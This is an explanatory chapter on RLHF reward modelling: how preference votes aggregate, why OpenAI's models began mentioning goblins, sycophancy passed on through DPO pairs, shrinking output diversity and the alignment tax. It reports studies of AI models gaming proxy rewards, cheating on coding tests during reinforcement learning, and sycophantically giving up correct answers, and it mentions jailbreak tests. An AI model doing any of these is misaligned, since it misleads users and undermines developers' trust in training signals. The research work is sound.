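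Their main theorem says that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average win rate against the others. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. For each answer, training adjusts the scores until the predicted wins add up to the actual ones:

sum over rivals of σ(r(answer) − r(rival)) = sum over rivals of P(answer beats rival).

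Raising an answer's score increases every term on the left, so an answer with a higher score must also have a higher average win rate.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows the share of votes for the first answer in each pair and the share that the best-fitting scores would predict.

| Comparison | Actual votes | Predicted votes |
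|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, so A's average win rate is 60%. They choose B over A only 40% of the time but always choose B over C, so B's average is 70%. C's average is 20%. The reward model scores B highest, about 0.31 above A, and predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. Training a policy with β = 4 would multiply the odds of B relative to A by about 3.4.

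There is a case for B, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. But the developers never decided to favour compromise over majority rule. The ranking also depends on which other answers happen to be in the data. Without C, A would rank first among the same raters.

Raters can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely rank B last, B's average win rate falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A comes first with 60%. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of its supporters did this. Paid annotators usually know too little about the other answers and votes to plan this, but an organised group of users might manage it.

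### What votes cannot reveal

A comparison also shows which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families pay for college. If most users are well off and find this information irrelevant, the reward model learns to give those answers low scores, even though the grant could decide whether some students can afford to go.

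Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% are poorer students who gain 10 points. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers without the information win 80% of the votes. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average user would lose 0.4, yet the votes would be the same. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such votes, however many there are.

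More varied raters help only up to a point here, because the other raters would still outvote low-income students even in a sample with the right share of them. Developers would need to ask raters how much an answer matters, give some groups' votes more weight, or let the answer depend on the student's situation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models should at least show where people's judgments differ. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, as does the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect split votes. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of votes scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules).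 The figure fell to 13.4% when the researchers used one version of the new method and scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Scoring an answer by its worst reception lets a few people with strong objections nearly veto it. That suits requests for dangerous help better than questions about religion or politics, where almost any substantial answer would offend somebody. The researchers tested only the reward models, so they did not show how a policy trained on such a cautious score would behave.

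### Rewards for individuals and groups

A more direct response to disagreement is to train with different rewards for different people. In the example with three answers, separate rewards for the two groups would give 60% of users A and 40% B, so everybody would get their first choice. PRISM and Community Alignment make this kind of training possible because they record who gave each rating.

Movva and colleagues tried a limited version with Community Alignment. They first measured how much the effect of each feature varied between annotators. The largest differences concerned paragraphs and bulleted lists. Annotators as a whole strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers then kept a shared model of preferences and added a personal weight for this feature:

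log-odds that A wins = shared prediction + personal weight × difference in the feature.

Each annotator's personal weight was estimated from up to 16 of their conversations. A penalty kept it close to the group's value unless the annotator's votes clearly supported a different one. The personal weight improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain was small, but the change affected only one feature and required little data.

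Personalisation is more worrying when the feature is flattery. Community Alignment's annotators tended to prefer answers that were optimistic and left out criticism. If a model weighted that feature by each person's preferences, it would give the most one-sided encouragement to the people who like it best. Yet replies can please people without serving them well, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Similarly, someone who always votes against refusals could end up with a model that rarely refuses them.

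A shared reward is an unreliable safeguard, because most raters may have the same harmful taste. Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals were pooled, and the reward model trained on them did worse than chance on safety. However, developers can inspect and correct one shared reward more easily than millions of personal ones.

Movva and colleagues therefore recommend choosing which features to personalise. They consider it low-risk to personalise formatting but more dangerous to personalise political content, since a model that adapts its politics to each user could create an echo chamber. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, also rejects the idea that a model should follow every preference it can represent. It presents learning diverse preferences as an intermediate step, with limits on personalisation still to be set. Under such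 limits, a developer could let users choose between lists and paragraphs while rewarding accuracy and safety in the same way for everyone.

Rewards for whole groups need less data about each person, but they rely on assumptions about what members of a group want. Movva and colleagues found that preferences for lists varied with age, gender and education, and that other preferences varied with country and politics. These are average differences, which can be poor guides to what an individual wants. Mire and colleagues warn against assuming that all speakers of African American Language want the same thing. They cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. A developer who rewarded replies in the user's own dialect could therefore make the model worse for some of the people they meant to help.

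## ChatGPT's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers on unrelated subjects. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had designed for one optional personality.

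### How OpenAI found the cause

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

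The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later. OpenAI then noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

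A playful prompt could explain some of these mentions, but not why they increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

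### A reward that favoured a word

OpenAI meant to reward a playful, nerdy style. Creature metaphors often went with that style, and the reward came to favour them too, which is a superficial preference.

The comparison doesn't show how much the word itself mattered, because an answer with a goblin in it may also have been funnier in other ways. Removing the word and scoring the same answer again would separate the two, but OpenAI describes no such test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, since by the covariance formula it is enough that answers containing them tend to score higher. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tic words, so the reward probably favoured more than one or two particular words. (Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.)

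It is unclear whether people's comparisons shaped this reward. Mother Jones attributes it to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI does not say what produced the scores. They could have come from a reward model trained on human preferences or from a model that graded answers against a description of the personality. The case is therefore good evidence that a proxy reward can favour a surface feature, but it does not show that human raters preferred answers that mentioned goblins.

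### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.03% to 0.09% without it.

Shared parameters could explain this. If an update adds the same amount to the log-odds of "goblin" under every prompt, the word's frequency rises by about the same factor wherever it is rare, which is the pattern OpenAI reports.

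The spread may have been less uniform in the released models. Learn AI Repeat's newsletter article *ChatGPT Goblins* gives second-hand figures that put the increase between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at 3,881% for the Nerdy personality and only 64% for the default one.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit into later training:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
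3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as samples for a model to imitate.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The evidence is weaker for the last two steps. OpenAI searched the sample answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin", but it doesn't say how many or report training the same model without them. So we can't tell how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from shared parameters.

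### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking, though the change did not retrain the model. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction there. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. It became public when OpenAI posted a Codex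 file on GitHub that included it twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published its explanation that same week, along with a command for running Codex without the instruction.

OpenAI's post is a company's account of its own mistake, but outsiders had seen the habit too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arena as confirming the trend from its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 had no instruction to suppress the habit. The LessWrong post also reports that about an hour of simple one-question tests produced no unprompted goblins. Both observations can be right if goblins were rare. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the word could have appeared in one answer in 100,000 or one in 1,000 before the 175% rise.

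### Goblins in a controlled test

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used goblins to study when a habit spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin. They kept the system prompt fixed during each training run, then tested the model under that prompt and others.

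The habit spread widely from the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The larger model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. The habit spread much less from persona prompts, such as the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, unless the model had already learned it without a system prompt.

| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
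|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone left goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When it followed the earlier training, it added about 22 percentage points. If OpenAI's reused answers taught the model to mention goblins in its default personality, they could likewise have made the habit spread further during later Nerdy training. But the experiment used imitation, whereas OpenAI's spread appeared during reinforcement learning. The 0.4% doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because it could still be a large proportional increase for a word that models seldom use.

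Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default personality that also influences its behaviour under other prompts, and that the effects of training spread furthest when the training prompt evokes a personality close to this default. They measured closeness using the model's internal activations. Across four habits, the further a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit was limited to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one.

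However, closeness explains less about goblins than about the other habits. When the researchers first trained a model to give its default answers under the nerdy prompt, the distance between the nerdy prompt and the default almost disappeared. Yet the gap in goblin mentions that later appeared between that prompt and others fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points, while the gap for sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6.

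They also tested a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. They penalised the model for moving away from its original answers when there was no system prompt, instead of applying a KL penalty on the training prompts. In the larger model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% without reducing them under the training prompt. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, a similar penalty reduced cheating on the tests from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%. The penalty can only preserve the starting model's behaviour, so it would not remove goblins that the model had learned earlier.

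### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but some habits leave no obvious trace in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how DPO made OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, more sycophantic. The researchers took 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and replied, as the user, with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

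In nearly half of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the winning answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the losing answer. Nobody judged these answers individually. Most of the other pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate of switching to 35% or 38% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 21% for the GPT-judged pairs.

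The large Qwen model itself gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time, and the small one 0.6%. Swapping the winners and losers lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%, but also lowered its accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, compared with 58% for the original version. But the pattern held across 15 new DPO models trained on pairs from different writers, where the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

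The mathematics of preference training suggests why. Suppose model C writes every winner and model R every loser. Given two answers, y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ is the winner is

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

The reward that best fits the labels therefore favours whatever C writes more often than R does, whether or not it makes an answer better. Switching to a wrong answer is about 22.5 times as common in the large Qwen model as in the small one, which corresponds to a reward of about 3.1. The training pairs contain no such switches, so the formula alone doesn't explain how the policy learns to make them. The effect of training on ordinary answers must also carry over to conversations in which the user objects.

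Blank and colleagues checked that the data didn't obviously reward sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs involved conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. None rewarded the model for abandoning a correct answer. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of winning answers and 6.4% of losing ones. When only one answer endorsed a false claim, that answer won just 10.6% of the time. The bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe therefore can't easily explain the result.

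Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the winning answers raised its sycophancy rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Imitating a model's answers can therefore pass on a habit, but using them as winners against another model's answers can pass it on more strongly.

The increase depended on how the user objected. In further tests, when the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The model trained on swapped pairs almost never gave in to a vague objection, but it gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

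### Why filtering did little

Blank and colleagues first tried to find the training pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then looked for pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one in a similar way. Removing the 60,000 closest matches barely reduced sycophancy. In earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, using the same method to filter out 30,000 pairs had reduced that behaviour by 63%.

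They also tried to select the most sycophantic pairs directly. They told a model to yield to social pressure and looked for the pairs in which this instruction most favoured the winning answer. Training on the top 25,000 pairs increased sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

The number of pairs mattered much more than which ones the researchers chose. The next table shows results for random selections from the Qwen data.

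| Pairs used for DPO | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Training on 75,000 pairs made the model about as sycophantic as the official version, which was trained on all 260,000, so discarding over 70% of the data would not reduce sycophancy. Training on only 10,000 pairs avoided most of the increase in sycophancy, but the model also learned less of what the preference data were meant to teach.

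A more practical remedy is to change which models write the answers. Tülu 3 learned from answers by many models, and DPO lowered its rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced those answers with the Qwen pairing, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. They tested this only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers would also have to measure each answer-writing model's habits in advance, including habits they had not thought to look for.

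## Answers that grow alike

A rater comparing two answers to a prompt doesn't see what the model would say if ten more people asked the same thing. Variety is a property of all the answers a policy might give, so neither a rater choosing between two of them nor a reward model scoring one at a time can reward it. Suppose ten jokes all score 2 points. A policy that tells each of them equally often gets an average reward of 2, and so does a policy that tells the same one every time. In the usual objective, only the KL penalty depends on the spread of answers, and it pulls that spread towards the base policy's.

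### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' choices also narrow the range of answers directly. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do the same, they will favour a conventional answer over an unusual one of equal quality. The researchers call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text what people usually write. The reward then has two parts:

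r(y) = q(y) + α ln π_base(y),

where q(y) is the true quality of answer y and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured how strongly the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one large base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from another.

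These estimates are clearly above zero, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. If clear answers tend to be more probable, part of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clarity.

### From a mild bias to one joke

Preference training multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(β r(y)), as described earlier. With the two-part reward, that factor includes exp(αβ ln π_base(y)), which is π_base(y) raised to the power αβ. The trained policy is therefore proportional to

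π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β q(y)).

Among equally good answers, the second factor is the same for all and drops out. What remains is the base policy raised to a power above one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. (*Verbalized Sampling* gives the exponent as 1 + α/β, because its β is the weight of the KL penalty.)

Suppose the base policy produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.5, training with β = 2 gives an exponent of 2, and β = 8 gives an exponent of 5.

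| | Base policy | Exponent 2 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Second joke | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Third joke | 20% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance that two users get the same joke | 38% | 50% | 85% |

The average quality of the jokes stays the same, so a test that scores answers one at a time would not detect the change.

The derivation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token. For answers of L tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57β/L. With β = 20, the exponent is 1.57 for a 20-token joke and 1.06 for a 200-token answer.

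### Asking for five answers with probabilities

The researchers' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a set of jokes that resembles the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

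They tested the method on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The next table shows average diversity scores, based on how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. A score of 0 means the answers all have the same meaning, and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
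| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By this measure, most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once, and adding the probabilities helped less. People who rated pairs of answers for diversity saw the same pattern in jokes. In stories, however, they saw almost no benefit from a plain list, which raised the score from 2.74 to 2.76 on a four-point scale, and a clearer benefit from adding probabilities, which raised it to 3.06.

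The quality of the writing, as scored by a language model, fell more in smaller models than in larger ones. The researchers also report that their method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, so much of the lost variety was still available. But the prompt's success is not evidence that raters' taste caused the loss, because the same prompt could also help a model that had narrowed for another reason.

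### What RLHF gave in return

The earlier paper *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured how much variety models lose in RLHF and what they gain. It compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that only imitated sample answers with versions that then went through RLHF. One set of models summarised Reddit posts, with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons as preference data, and the other followed general instructions.

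The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning, and in whether their sentences contradicted or implied one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. By some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike, which suggests that the policy had learned a style that it used whatever the prompt.

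In return, models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs than models trained by imitation. For example, the researchers took summarisers trained on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF's advantage grew as the test moved further from the training data. A developer who skipped RLHF to keep answers varied might therefore get a model that performs worse on new tasks. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable or a weakness of current methods.

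### The same metaphor from many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models gives users less variety than one might expect, because different models tend to favour similar answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from people's conversations with chatbots. For 100 of these questions, they drew 50 answers from each of 25 models, using settings that encourage variety, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale with a maximum of 1.

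In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The 50 most similar answers to a question typically came from about eight models.

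Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these numbers mean. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between random pairs of answers to different questions, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using data from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The low end of the range between models is therefore about what one would expect from answers with different ideas. Some convergence remains, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that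 the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

In the original paper's best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. This contradicts the description of two groups, but it shows even stronger concentration on one idea. When they tested newer models on 12 topics, the answers about time were among the least varied.

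Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these questions would be. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that use it may be imitating people faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so the similarity could also come from shared pretraining data or from training on other models' output.

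### When the objective favours one answer

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bias to the training objective, not the raters. It considers a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximises reward without a KL penalty, the policy gives that answer every time, so its answers don't reflect what the other 49% prefer.

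With the penalty, the result also depends on the base policy. For two answers,

trained odds = base odds × (preference odds)^β.

Suppose a user asks for a drink and the model suggests either coffee or tea.

| Base policy suggests coffee | Raters who prefer coffee | β | Trained policy suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 4 | 84% |
| 90% | 60% | 1 | 93% |
| 90% | 40% | 1 | 86% |

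The policy matches the raters only in the first row, where the base policy is evenly split and β is 1. In the second row, stronger optimisation exaggerates the majority's preference. In the last row, most raters prefer tea, but the base policy's existing tendency outweighs their votes. The objective can therefore favour either the majority's answer or the base policy's usual one. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", a minority's answer all but disappears.

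When they sampled pairs of answers, their base models often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length contributes, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If so, part of the imbalance reflects the answers' length rather than the opinions they express.

### Telling the causes apart

The two explanations differ most clearly for answers that are equally good. If such answers get equal rewards, the standard objective leaves their relative shares unchanged for any β, so the three jokes would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Narrowing beyond the base policy's spread therefore requires a difference in reward. Where most people really prefer one answer, strong optimisation can cause the narrowing even if people have no preference for familiar text.

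The HelpSteer estimate supports the first explanation because equally correct answers received different ratings, but it doesn't measure how much variety a policy loses as a result. A direct test would train two policies with the same objective, one on ordinary comparisons and the other on comparisons balanced so that familiar and unusual answers of equal quality win equally often.

Errors in the reward model could also create the difference. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less strongly with people's average ratings among answers of similar quality. A policy would then learn to favour whichever of several equally good answers happened to score highest. However, correlations usually fall when the ratings vary little, so this drop alone doesn't show that the reward models were worse on those answers.

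A study of an open model suggests that much of the narrowing happens before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 from the same base model. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

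| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think first imitated answers from only two models. Instruct started from Think after that stage and imitated answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety before DPO removed more. DPO therefore had very different effects depending on the training before it. A human taste for familiar text can't directly explain the effect of the Qwen pairs in Instruct's preference data, because nobody judged those answers individually.

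RL-Zero was trained from the base model using reinforcement learning, with no imitation or DPO, and kept most of its variety. But in story writing it won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, while Think and Instruct won more than 97%.

### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, OLMo 3's base model was right in 56% of attempts and its Think model in 93%. If 16 attempts all give the correct answer, their similarity is a sign of reliability. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer.

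Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers only. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of the drop came from removing faulty programs. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, 83% remained. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models kept more variety among high-quality answers.

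Narrowing can still do harm on factual questions if raters can't tell a common misconception from the truth. Suppose the base policy gives the misconception 60% of the time and the truth the other 40%. If both answers look equally good to raters, an exponent of 2 raises the misconception's share to 69%.

Stories and questions about values have many acceptable answers. For story prompts, 16 answers from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, but this fell to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Each user probably gets a better story, but thirty pupils who give the model the same exercise will get much the same story. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers still sometimes contradicted each other, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that reflected several points of view or confusion.

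### Rewarding variety during training

One way to preserve variety is to add a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −ln π(y) over the policy's own answers and is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. If the bonus has weight w, the exponent on the base policy becomes

(1 + αβ) / (1 + wβ).

Setting w equal to α brings the exponent back to 1 and cancels the bias toward familiar text. But the bonus also reduces the influence of quality, from β to β / (1 + wβ). In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 2, a bonus of weight 0.5 restores the three jokes to 50%, 30% and 20%. With that bonus, training multiplies a joke's odds against a rival one point worse by only 2.7, instead of 7.4.

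Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that the policy's odds between two answers match people's preferences. To avoid encouraging gibberish, their practical version keeps the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the base policy. The gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 with a smaller model. But Llama's answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average and became less varied by the researchers' own measure, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

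*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to ordinary RLHF. It reports that output diversity rose by an average of 18.3% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 14.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one. On a set of general instructions, the method also beat ordinary PPO on diversity in an average of 62% of comparisons. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also pursue both diversity and quality during reinforcement learning.

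A reward for novelty is itself a proxy, and a policy may satisfy it by changing its wording but not its ideas. OLMo 3 Think's story answers varied much more in wording than the base model's (0.80 versus 0.23), but less in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). A developer who rewarded only new wording could count this as a success.

Jiang and colleagues favour changes to training partly because they think users shouldn't have to know special prompts to get varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can add such prompts themselves. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on 15 models, the strongest prompts, such as one telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share of answers from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers that a language model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were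 impossible to classify.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the loss of variety at the prompting stage alone. They base this on testing one change to how the model responds: when they turned off Think's reasoning, its answers stayed just as similar. They did not ask it for five answers at once.

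## Useful behaviour lost outside the feedback

Preference training can damage calibration and variety even on the kinds of prompts raters judged. It can also weaken performance on tasks they rarely saw. Raters strongly preferred answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT to GPT-3's, but versions of InstructGPT trained with ordinary RLHF did much worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation.

### What InstructGPT's raters saw

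Nineteen of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. OpenAI had chosen contractors who recognised sensitive content well and tended to agree with the researchers' judgments.

For reading and translation, the mix of tasks probably mattered more than who the raters were. Of the customer prompts used to train the reward model, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing and 11.2% were requests for brainstorming. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, and 1.9% were requests to extract information from one. Translation had no category of its own.

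The table shows how the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, scored out of 100 on four public tests after seeing some solved examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading, and DROP often requires counting or comparing numbers. Their scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The French-to-English translation score measures overlap with a reference translation, and the HellaSwag score measures how often a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

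| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Researchers call this loss of ability from alignment training an alignment tax. RLHF did not lower every score, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% on a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion. The imitation column is only an approximate intermediate stage between GPT-3 and RLHF, because the RLHF models started from a version that had gone through the sample answers twice instead of 16 times, with some pretraining text mixed in.

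### Mixing pretraining text back in

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective:

average reward − KL penalty + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text.

This term also rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text, as pretraining did. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, and set γ to 27.8. The last column of the table shows that the SQuAD score recovered completely, the DROP and translation scores regained about three-quarters of what they had lost, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's.

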